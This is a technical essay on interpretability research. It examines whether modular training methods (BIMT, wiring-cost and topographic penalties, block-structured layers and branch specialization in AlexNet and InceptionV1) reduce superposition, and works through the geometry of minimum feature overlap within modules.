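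Swapping neurons cannot change superposition by itself. It reorders the components of every feature's direction in the same way, which leaves the dot products between features unchanged. Any reduction in superposition under BIMT must come from how training then changes the weights.

The penalty is lower for features that lie along neuron axes. If all connections have the same length, a weight vector with a Euclidean norm of 1 incurs a penalty of 1 when it points along a single axis, 1.41 when it is split equally between two neurons and 10 when it is split equally among 100. But the penalty contains no term for the overlap between two features.

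### What the trained networks looked like

In the simplest test, Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network with two outputs to compute two unrelated formulas, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The trained network consisted of two parallel modules with no visible connections between them, each using only the two inputs its formula needed.

BIMT also revealed intermediate steps in a network's calculations. In a network that computed x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one hidden layer had only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares. For the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a single active neuron in a late layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

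Superposition would have been of little use to these networks, because each formula needs only a few intermediate quantities, fewer than the available neurons. The inputs also varied continuously between −1 and 1, so they were almost never zero, and in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features that are always active don't share dimensions. The formula experiments show that BIMT can make an already simple computation visible, but they don't test whether it can separate hundreds of rarely active features.

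A harder task was to combine two permutations of four objects. The 24 such permutations form a group called S₄, and the network represented each one as an embedding, a list of 32 trainable numbers. After BIMT, only nine of the 32 embedding neurons were active. One had a value of 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Most of the others were active only for permutations in a particular subgroup of S₄ or a shifted copy of one.

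A 3 × 3 matrix also has nine entries, and the 3 × 3 matrices that rotate and reflect a tetrahedron form a representation of S₄. Liu, Gan and Tegmark treat the match as agreement with theory. But when they fitted a linear transformation of these matrices to the learned embedding, the best fit left 56% of the embedding's squared size unexplained. The even-odd neuron alone rules out an exact fit, because no linear combination of the nine matrix entries gives the parity of a permutation. The researchers suspect that the network combined several representations.

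Whether this embedding contains superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each permutation is a feature, 24 features share nine dimensions, so some must overlap. If the features are properties such as parity, there may be one per neuron.

In another experiment, the network added two numbers modulo 59. Its connections formed a tree with three separate modules at the input. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a ring in the plane of two neurons, and in the third they formed a bow tie across three neurons. Earlier researchers had found such rings only after principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation. Here the rings were already aligned with neurons, probably because the penalty also applied to the embeddings.

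The modules did not work independently. The intact network was always right, but removing one module reduced its accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. Random guessing would give about 1.7%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the arrangement to majority voting.

A network might need to add scores from several modules because a single ring barely distinguishes the correct answer from its neighbours. If 59 numbers lie evenly around a ring and a module scores each answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. A ring with a different frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so answers that are close together on one ring can be far apart on another. Adding the scores from these rings makes the correct answer stand out. If the network works this way, studying one module would explain only part of each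 answer.

The exact modules also depended on the starting weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 noticeably changed the later connections, though the modules mostly stayed in the same places. The number of modules varied with the random starting point and was usually an odd number. A researcher would therefore have to label each network's modules from scratch.

BIMT worked less cleanly in a two-layer transformer trained on in-context regression. The input contained one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, followed by a new number x, and the transformer had to work out the multiplier w to predict wx. After training, few neurons were active and several correlated with w, but no single neuron determined it, despite the strong pressure to save connections. Two pairs of neurons each encoded w nonlinearly.

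In transformers, neurons can swap places only within the same attention head, the unit that moves information between words or other parts of the input. Layers that write to the shared residual stream must all use the same order of neurons. Liu, Gan and Tegmark also removed layer normalization, which rescales the activations, because it works against sparsity. They had no principled way to keep it, but large language models usually depend on some form of it.

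### Testing BIMT with automated circuit discovery

Modules that look clear in a diagram may not help other interpretability methods. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Nainani looked for circuits, small sets of neurons responsible for a particular ability, such as detecting circles or straight lines.

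To find the circle circuit, Nainani ran the network on an image of an 8, which contains closed loops, and on an image of a 3, which doesn't. The algorithm then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second and selected the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. These neurons formed the circuit. A good circuit is small and reproduces the full network's outputs. The table shows the remaining difference in the output scores (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit.

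| Training method | Difference, circles | Difference, straight lines | Sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 |
| L₁ with distance costs | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.982 |
| L₁ with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.963 |
| L₁ only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 |
| No regularization | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |

Every regularized network gave much better circuits than the unregularized one. BIMT clearly improved on plain L₁ for circles, but for straight lines the two were almost equal. Nainani also reports that BIMT made the search faster, but the difference was small (93.8 seconds instead of 94.3 for circles, and 84.5 instead of 86.1 for straight lines). Methods with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory during training.

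The confidence intervals come from resampling images for one trained network per method, so they don't include variation between training runs. That variation could be substantial, given how easily BIMT's layout changes.

A circuit of a few neurons can reproduce an output even if each neuron has several meanings. Nainani warns that BIMT might remove so many connections that the remaining neurons all become polysemantic, but the experiment did not test for this.

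### Wiring costs in recurrent and reinforcement-learning networks

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied BIMT to a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activations back into itself at each time step. They arranged 400 hidden neurons in a 20 × 20 grid and trained them on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with animals. Many of the tasks shared subtasks. The penalty was

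λ(sum of all absolute weights and biases + A Σ Dᵢⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is a recurrent weight and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the neurons it connects. Distance costs therefore applied only within the hidden layer, while L₁ regularization applied everywhere.

About 100 neurons remained important. Liu and colleagues grouped them by how much each neuron's activity varied in each task, and neurons in the same group tended to be close together on the grid. To check this, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network had fewer isolated neurons and more compact groups than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with L₁ alone or without regularization looked no different from their own shuffled versions.

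Recurrent networks can form functional groups without any distance cost, as earlier work on the same tasks had found. BIMT also made such groups locally connected and put them in separate regions. Strong connections remained at distances of about 0.6 of the grid's width, and these probably link the groups. The grouping is by task, so it doesn't show how many features each group represents or whether they overlap.

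Some methods penalize distance differently. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) trains small networks to move an agent around a grid and replaces d|w| with roughly log(d|w| + 1). At a distance of 1, the total penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2. L₁ regularization would penalize both equally, so the logarithm adds pressure to concentrate weight in fewer connections.

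With a strong enough penalty, the networks developed a separate module for movement along each axis. Soligo and colleagues needed both distance penalties and swaps to get the most modular networks. A wiring penalty discourages modules from sharing information, but it cannot remove information that both need. When the agent had to find one of two keys, both modules still used the input that identified the right key, even under the strongest penalty.

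*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn the positions of their neurons instead of having them fixed in advance. Modularity rose steadily with stronger regularization when the penalty increased with connection length, but without a distance penalty it seemed to peak under weaker regularization.

### Topographic training

Topographic training also gives neurons positions, but it encourages neighbouring neurons to be similar. In the visual areas of the brain, for example, neurons that respond to faces cluster together. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes similarity between neighbours as a proxy for short wiring. However, neighbouring neurons can respond alike and still have many long connections.

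Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arrange the neurons of a layer on a two-dimensional sheet. For each input to the layer, the weights to all the neurons form a map Cᵢ on this sheet. Shrinking the map by a factor of three in each direction and enlarging it again gives a blurred copy C′ᵢ. With N such maps, the loss is

training loss − (τ/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · C′ᵢ) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖C′ᵢ‖)

Each fraction is the cosine similarity between a map and its blurred copy, and τ sets the strength of the effect. Smooth maps change little when blurred, so their cosine similarity is close to 1.

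This loss doesn't penalize connections. If an input sends a weight of 5 to every neuron in the layer, its map is perfectly smooth and gets the best possible score, even though every connection is present. Doubling all the weights leaves the loss unchanged but would double the penalty under BIMT. Deb and colleagues note that their method doesn't explicitly remove weights.

Topographic training could even make superposition worse. Deb and colleagues measured the effective dimensionality of the activations, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², where the vᵢ are the variances along the principal components. This equals 100 if 100 directions vary equally and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. Smoother networks had lower effective dimensionality in both vision and language models. If a smoother network represents as many features as a less smooth one, it has fewer strongly used dimensions to fit them into. It might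 instead have dropped or merged some features, and effective dimensionality cannot distinguish these possibilities.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) removes connections by design and trains with the ordinary task loss, without a topographic term. In a standard transformer, attention compares one word's list of numbers, the query, with another word's list, the key, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, QKᵀ. Topoformer places the entries on a grid and computes QMKᵀ, where M is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that matches each key entry with a group of nearby query entries. The attention output also passes through a layer with only local connections.

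In a 16-layer language model, this produced smooth regions that responded more to sentences about animate things than inanimate ones, or more to concrete sentences than abstract ones. However, Binhuraib and colleagues found that the average activity patterns for the two kinds of sentence in each pair were very similar, so the maps show small differences on top of a largely shared response rather than areas devoted to one kind of meaning.

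The result also depends on whether the penalty compares neighbouring neurons' weights or their activations. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that, in convolutional networks, penalizing differences in weights produced smooth clusters. Penalizing differences in activations produced an alternating pattern, because the network could satisfy the penalty with isolated pairs of highly correlated neurons.

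Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether topography makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Their penalty, α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², adds up the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring neurons. They call it TopoLoss, a name Deb and colleagues use for a different formula. They trained vision transformers to sort photographs into 100 classes and scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how selectively it responded to particular classes. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it.

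They did find that the penalty gave groups of neurons more influence together. For each class, they took the 16 neurons that it activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons. With the penalty, the ratio was 2.79. But the 16 neurons were still spread across most of the sheet. The penalty reduced the average distance between them by only about 6%, from 10.60 to 9.95 grid steps, compared with 10.62 for randomly chosen neurons.

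## What happens to features when layers are split into blocks?

Clusterability regularizers and wiring-length penalties discourage connections between modules, but training can keep one that is useful enough. With block-structured weights, the designer decides before training which neurons may connect, and the other connections never exist. The blocks therefore get a perfect structural modularity score whatever the network learns, so the score is uninformative. The open questions are which features end up in which block and whether they still overlap.

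### Removing the connections between blocks

A block-diagonal matrix is zero except in blocks that each join one group of inputs to one group of outputs. This one has four inputs, four outputs and two blocks:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first row means y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂. The four paths from x₁ and x₂ to y₃ and y₄ are missing, as are the four from x₃ and x₄ to y₁ and y₂, so the layer keeps 8 of its 16 weights. In general, dividing n inputs and n outputs into k equal blocks leaves k × (n/k)² = n²/k weights, which is 1/k of the original n².

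As long as the following layers have the same blocks, x₁ cannot affect anything in the other block. A ReLU between the layers doesn't change this because it acts on each neuron separately. But a single dense layer ends the isolation, since each of its neurons can receive input from every block.

Grouped convolutions apply the same idea to the channels of an image network. AlexNet is a well-known example. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) divided it between two graphics processors (GPUs) because it was too big for the memory of one, as described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers read only from channels on their own GPU, while those in the third layer read from all channels. The second layer has 256 filters, each covering 5 × 5 positions in 48 of the previous layer's 96 channels. It therefore has 307,200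 weights, instead of the 614,400 it would have if each filter read from all 96 channels.

A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and cannot read from them until they rejoin. InceptionV1, another image classifier, has nine sets of four branches. (Unlike the networks in a mixture of experts, all the branches process every input.)

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained small transformer language models with six attention heads of 86 dimensions each. A dense matrix that mixes all 516 dimensions has 266,256 weights, while a block-diagonal one that keeps the heads separate has 44,376, a sixth as many. They also tried a compromise with one number for each pair of heads, 36 in all, which lets a head receive a scaled copy of another head's values. Even in the strictest version, the matrices that determine what each head attends to remained dense, so the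 content a head passed on stayed in its own block, but what it attended to could depend on all the others.

### Branch specialization

Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two GPUs to save memory and found that the first-layer filters on one GPU mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it. This happened in every training run, although the two GPUs' roles were sometimes swapped.

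In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) retrained AlexNet and found the same division between black-and-white edge filters and colour detectors. They also found it in other architectures with the first few layers split in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

In InceptionV1, branches in deeper layers specialize in particular features. The layer mixed3a has 256 neurons, 32 of them in a branch with 5 × 5 filters. That branch contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. In the next layer, mixed3b, the 5 × 5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 curve-related ones.

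If the nine colour detectors were placed at random, the first would have a 32 in 256 chance of landing in the branch, the second a 31 in 255 chance, and so on. The probability that all nine land there is

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 400 million. For the curve neurons, Voss and colleagues put the probability below one in 10²⁰. They may have picked these categories because the pattern was striking, but that hardly matters here. With 1,000 categories of nine neurons to choose from, the chance that any of them would fall entirely in this branch is still only about one in 400,000.

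These odds rule out random placement, but filter size could also explain the pattern. The 5 × 5 branches have larger filters than their neighbours, which may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with similar features. If filter size alone were responsible, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is a good argument that filter size isn't the whole explanation, though it could still contribute. AlexNet is a cleaner case because its two branches have filters of the same size.

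Specialization is much less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues saw something like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each assigned to a branch, rather than one overall split, and they were not confident that the pattern was more than noise. This is possibly because the third layer takes input from both branches, so both halves of the fourth layer can receive information about colour and shape. Clear specialization in later layers tended to occur when a branch made up only a small part of a layer. A network divided into a few large blocks, as in much modular training, may therefore specialize less visibly than the InceptionV1 examples suggest.

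### Why features gather in one branch

Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Suppose one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors in its first layer. Its second layer can read only from that branch, so it tends to build features that use colour. Training then rewards the first layer for supplying more colour detectors. They presented this as an intuition and did not test it directly.

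The loop would explain why features gather, but not why the same division appears repeatedly. Voss and colleagues propose that ordinary networks already contain this division and that branches only make it visible. They took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of an unbranched part of InceptionV1 and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate high frequencies (fine detail) from low ones.

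This led to the prediction that a network with more than two branches should also divide its features by frequency. A small network with four branches in its first layer seemed to do so. One branch had high-frequency black-and-white filters, another had mostly black-and-white filters of medium frequency, and the other two had colour filters of medium and low frequency. But this was only one network, and the researchers identified the groups by eye.

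Branches can specialize even if they are identical in design. In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) trained 16 copies of a small network together on CIFAR-10, summing their outputs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. Some became important for particular classes, while others produced almost no output. Branches also specialized within classes. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about pictures of their whole bodies.

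The gradient helps to explain this. For a weight w in branch k, it is the product of two factors:

(effect of w on the output of branch k) × (slope of the loss with respect to the summed output)

The right-hand factor is the same for all branches. Once one branch has removed the error on a certain kind of image, this factor is close to zero for those images, and the other branches have little left to learn from them. When Brokman and Gilboa added more branches in a toy problem with single-neuron branches, the number of active ones stayed almost constant.

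Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, worked out this competition for networks without nonlinear functions. Their features are the singular vectors that link inputs to outputs in the training data. For strong features, they derive approximately

dp₁/dp₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(D−1)

where p₁ and p₂ measure how strongly a layer in each pathway carries the feature, and D is the number of layers. Suppose p₁ is 10% larger than p₂. With two layers, it also grows 1.1 times as fast, so its lead stays at 10%. With seven layers, it grows 1.77 times as fast and the lead widens, until one pathway carries nearly all of the feature. Simulations showed the same trend, including with ReLUs.

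The theory explains why a single feature might end up in one branch, but not why related features end up in the same one, since each feature's pathway depended on the random starting weights. It also doesn't show whether branches reduce superposition, because singular vectors are at right angles by definition and the simulated networks had 1,000 neurons per hidden layer to represent at most eight of them.

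This result assumes that training takes very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that larger steps can undo the specialization. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the curvature of the loss there, and the curvature is higher when one pathway carries a feature alone than when pathways share it. For a feature of strength 1 in two 20-layer pathways, the curvature is 20 if one pathway carries everything and about 10.7 if they share equally. With a step size between 0.1 and 0.187, training cannot settle on the specialized solution but can settle on a more balanced one.

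In the simulations, one pathway took over the feature at first. Its output then began to oscillate, and part of the signal moved back to the other pathway. Kim and Lee saw the same pattern in a small nonlinear network with two pathways. If this also holds for large networks, how well blocks separate features could depend on the learning rate.

### Counting features instead of neurons

Voss and colleagues counted neurons, but a feature's direction can involve many neurons in several branches. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, first trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on individual branches, expecting each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. But in SAEs later trained on the whole of mixed3b, many features seemed to be spread across branches. Even the feature most specific to the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there.

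Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which agrees with the earlier neuron counts. Although every curve neuron was in one branch, no curve feature was entirely in that branch. Gorton calls this cross-branch superposition and warns that an SAE trained on a single branch will miss some features because of it. Interpreting the blocks of a modular network one at a time could have the same problem.

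In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) asked the same question about five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each sparse autoencoder covered a whole layer and represented each activation vector with 32 active features. In mixed4a, the 5 × 5 branch seemed to specialize in complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In later layers, the 5 × 5 branch seemed to specialize in animals, first in particular poses or positions and then in particular species. A branch with 1 × 1 filters in mixed4d seemed to specialize in colour.

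The evidence for these specializations is thin. Bozoukov gives five examples and traces one circuit from features for animals facing left or right to features for the fur and legs of dogs. Graphs show how much of each feature lies in a branch, but Bozoukov does not classify all the features, so there is no count comparable to 30 curve neurons out of 30.

The paper's threshold for specialization is also low. The paper describes one feature in the circuit as specialized because about 40% of its norm comes from neurons in the 5 × 5 branch. If this is the Euclidean norm, a feature spread evenly over a layer would have √(1/8), or about 35%, of its norm in a branch with an eighth of the neurons, so 40% would be barely more than an even spread would give. Many animal features in mixed4d had shares of 40% to 60%, so some may be moderately concentrated in the branch, but few would be confined to it.

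Attention heads, which work in parallel within a transformer layer and each produce their own block of numbers, show a similar pattern. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten SAE features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. For example, one head both copied digits and completed web addresses, and switching it off harmed both abilities more than switching off any other head in its layer.

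Stricter separation may make heads more specialized. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly to the word or phrase that a pronoun refers to. In the model with block-diagonal attention, one head did so in 48.3% of cases, while the heads of the dense model reached around 25% to 30%. However, a head that performs one function well can still perform others.

### Where the blocks rejoin

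A network split into blocks must eventually combine their outputs. InceptionV1 concatenates its branches' outputs and passes them all to the next layer. This keeps each branch's neurons separate until then, but connecting them all to the next layer takes many weights.

Residual networks, including transformers, add the outputs together instead. Each component reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Voss and colleagues point out that one can therefore treat the components partly as parallel branches, especially in very deep networks, where a layer's exact position may matter less. They call this an efficient way to mix branches, since each branch needs only enough weights to read from the stream and write to it.

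Splitting a layer into branches also gives features a new place to overlap. Suppose five branches have one neuron each, and each neuron represents one feature, so there is no superposition inside the branches. But if all five write to a two-dimensional residual stream, their directions have to overlap, and they may form the same pentagon as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

Real transformers are under similar pressure. In GPT-2 small, the heads in each layer together output as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions. Across 12 layers, the heads alone could write in up to 12 times as many directions as the stream can represent without interference, and other components write to it too.

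Voss and colleagues expected the residual stream to be "unusually polysemantic" for a network of this kind, but they did not measure it. Even if they are right, the features might only be tilted relative to the stream's axes rather than overlapping, because adding up outputs does nothing to align features with those axes.

One remedy is to divide the residual stream as well. In Kerce and Fox's strictest model, each head writes only to its own 86 dimensions, so features from different heads cannot overlap. They also keep two running totals, one for attention outputs and one for feed-forward outputs. Removing the attention total increased the loss by 36%, while removing the feed-forward total increased it by 9.5%, which they take as evidence that the two have different functions.

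The two totals share the same 516 dimensions, and most components take their sum as input, so a feature in one total can still interfere with a feature in the other. Features can also overlap within a head's 86 dimensions. Kerce and Fox did not measure superposition in the totals or within the heads.

### Crowding inside a specialized branch

The 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b is perhaps the best example of a specialized block, and features seem to overlap even there. Gorton trained an SAE on this branch alone and recovered features matching the known curve neurons, as well as additional curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. These additional detectors must combine neurons that also have other roles.

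One neuron in the branch responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE described it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third for both together. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger pressure to use few features. The combined feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, as expected if two separate curve detectors shared the neuron. All the curve neurons had formed in this branch, but the features they represent still shared neurons.

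## Can superposition survive inside a module?

Curve features in InceptionV1 still shared neurons even though they were grouped in one branch, and geometry suggests that this should be common. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the feature directions must overlap by some minimum amount. Dividing the features and neurons evenly among modules doesn't change this minimum. But modules do affect which features overlap, how strongly they overlap and how much the layer can compute.

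### The minimum overlap

Suppose a layer represents n features in d dimensions, with n at least as large as d, and every feature direction has length one. As in the toy model, the directions are the columns of a matrix W, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair. The total overlap is the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different features, so each pair counts twice. Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound on this total in three steps:

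1. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the squared length of a direction, which is 1. The diagonal therefore adds up to n, and so do the eigenvalues of the matrix.
2. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d of them equal n/d, which gives d × (n/d)² = n²/d.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries account for n of this, and the rest is the overlap.

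The result is

total overlap ≥ n²/d − n

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 25/2 − 5 = 7.5, which the regular pentagon reaches. Each direction has a squared dot product of about 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and about 0.655 with each of the two more distant directions, for a total of 1.5 per feature. In general, directions reach the minimum when WWᵀ equals n/d times the identity matrix, which is called a tight frame.

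### Dividing the layer into equal modules

Now divide the layer into k modules, each with n/k features and d/k neurons, and assume that each feature's direction stays inside one module. Features in different modules then have no overlap. Within one module, the minimum is

(n/k)² / (d/k) − n/k = (n²/d − n) / k

Adding up the k modules gives n²/d − n again. The table works this out for 400 features and 100 neurons.

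| | One layer of 100 neurons | Four modules of 25 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features per neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum total overlap | 1,200 | 4 × 300 = 1,200 |
| Features that can overlap with a given feature | 399 | 99 |
| Average squared overlap of these pairs, at the minimum | 0.0075 | 0.0303 |
| Lower bound on the largest overlap | 0.087 | 0.174 |

The last row is the Welch bound. The largest overlap is at least the root-mean-square overlap, which is itself at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). Dividing the layer into k modules raises this bound by a factor of about √k, because the same total squared overlap is spread over fewer pairs.

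A researcher looking for what interferes with a feature would have 99 candidates to check instead of 399, but each would interfere about twice as strongly. The stronger interference could be harder for the network to remove. The toy model cancels small positive readings with a negative bias, which also hides faint features. An overlap of 0.174 needs a bias about twice as large as an overlap of 0.087 does.

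Modules don't change the smallest possible error for linear readers. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. Shi and colleagues show that if a linear reader uses each feature's own direction, its total expected squared error equals the total overlap, so it is at least 1,200 here. Choosing the reading directions separately can reduce the error to as little as n − d = 300. With four modules, this limit is 4 × (100 − 25), which is also 300. These limits don't apply to a reader with a ReLU, which can do better when features are rare.

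### Unequal modules and the division of capacity

The minimum rises if some modules have more features per neuron than others. For modules with nᵢ features and dᵢ neurons, it is the sum of nᵢ²/dᵢ over all modules, minus n, which is smallest when every module has the same ratio of features to neurons. If one of the four modules represents 160 features and the others 80 each, the minimum increases from 1,200 to 1,392. A designer who gives every module the same number of neurons without knowing how many features each will need may therefore increase the total overlap.

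Features also differ in importance, so a network may need to give some more space than others. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) study how a network should divide its dimensions among features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets, which Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. The features' capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, so 400 features in 100 dimensions get at most a quarter of a dimension each on average, with or without modules.

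In their toy model, the correct output is Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network has fewer squaring neurons than features. The best network gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the least important ones. The rest share dimensions so that a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. For features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, sharing reduces the loss only if their fourth moment is above 3. Rare features tend to meet this condition. The condition depends on the data, so dividing the network into modules doesn't change it.

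Modules can prevent the best division of capacity among features, because a feature in one module cannot use capacity in another. Suppose a network has two neurons and four features, two with importance 2 and two with importance 1, and each feature is active on one input in 11. According to the formula of Scherlis and colleagues, each more important feature should get 0.75 of a dimension and each less important one 0.25. Two single-neuron modules can achieve this if each holds one feature of each kind. But if one module holds both of the more important features and the other holds both of the less important ones, every feature gets 0.5, and the expected loss rises by a third, from 12.5 to 16.7.

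### Which features share a module

The total overlap weights all pairs of features equally. But overlap between two features does the most harm when both are active on the same input, so how much superposition harms the network depends on which features share a module.

For example, suppose features A₁ and A₂ are always active together, and so are B₁ and B₂. Each pair is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other pair, and the strength of each active feature varies independently between 0 and 1. The network has two modules of one neuron each.

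If A₁ and A₂ share a neuron, storing them in opposite directions works badly because they partly cancel every time. It is better to store their sum and read each feature as half of it. This gives an expected squared error of 1/12 whenever the pair is active. Averaged over all inputs, the error is 0.1/12 for each neuron, or about 0.017 for both neurons.

If A₁ instead shares a neuron with B₁, and A₂ with B₂, opposite directions work well because both readings are exact unless both pairs are active. That happens on 1% of inputs, and the expected error is then 1/3 per neuron, so the total error averages about 0.0067 per input. Grouping the related features therefore makes the error 2.5 times as large. If each pair were active on only 1% of inputs, grouping would make it 25 times as large.

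Toy models tend to learn the mixed arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store two sets of three features in three dimensions, where the features of each set occurred together. Training often produced three pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with one feature from each set in every pair. If a modularity penalty then aligned these pairs with neurons, each module would hold two unrelated features. Interference would be low, but the modules would have no clear function.

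When there isn't enough room to keep co-occurring features at right angles, the toy models tend to place them close together, so that they strengthen each other's readings instead of cancelling them. With even less room, the model merges them into one direction and can no longer tell them apart. In a model with six features in three co-occurring pairs, this merging increased as the features became more common. A researcher might mistake the smaller number of directions in such a module for a simpler representation, when the network has lost information.

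However, features with related meanings don't always occur together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses the example of rock, paper and scissors, which are related even though a player chooses only one at a time. A two-neuron module can therefore store them 120 degrees apart without error. But fur, ears and eyes often appear in the same photograph, so a module for animals would have to represent them all at once. Dividing a network by topic could therefore reduce or increase interference, depending on whether related features mostly exclude each other or occur together.

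The number of dimensions a module needs also depends on how many of its features can be active at once. Shi and colleagues report that, for a single linear map to read every combination of s active features, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of s. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 20 active features need 400 dimensions. If four modules each have at most five active features, each module needs only 25 dimensions, for a total of 100. But if all 20 active features can fall in any one of the four modules, each module needs 400 dimensions, for a total of 1,600.

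More sophisticated decoders search for the few features that best explain the activations, and the number of dimensions they need grows only in proportion to s. By the same rough calculation, they need 20 dimensions in total without modules, 20 with modules if activity is spread evenly among them, and 80 if any module may have to represent all 20 active features.

### Do modular layers have room for fewer features?

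Golechha and colleagues argue that a modular layer can represent exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular directions than an ordinary one. They expect this to reduce the number of features the network uses and make those features easier to find.

Their argument uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. According to this result, a linear map can compress N points into d dimensions while changing the squared distances between them by a factor of at most 1 ± ε, as long as

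N < e^(ε²d/8)

Compressing perpendicular directions in this way leaves them nearly perpendicular if ε is small. For a modular layer, Golechha and colleagues apply the formula to each module separately and add the results. They leave out the factor ε²/8, which greatly affects the numbers.

With ε = 0.5, a network of 1,000 neurons is guaranteed e^31.25 directions, or about 4 × 10¹³. Splitting it into four modules of 250 neurons reduces the guarantee to about 2,500 directions per module, or about 10,000 in total, which is still ten times the number of neurons. A network that needs 5,000 features, an average of five per neuron, could store them with or without the modules.

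The lemma also gives only a lower bound on how many directions fit. With ε = 0.3, that bound falls from about 77,000 for the whole layer to about 67 for the four modules, even though 1,000 neurons always have room for 1,000 perpendicular directions. The true maximum probably also falls steeply if every feature has to stay in one module. This limit would reduce superposition only if the network would otherwise use more features than the modules can hold. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder may not be able to tell apart every sum of near-perpendicular directions.

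If features stay inside modules, finding them takes less compute. A sparse autoencoder with 400 features for a layer of 100 neurons needs 40,000 dictionary weights. Four autoencoders, each with 100 features for a module of 25 neurons, need 10,000 in total. But each autoencoder still has to find four features per neuron, so superposition remains within each module.

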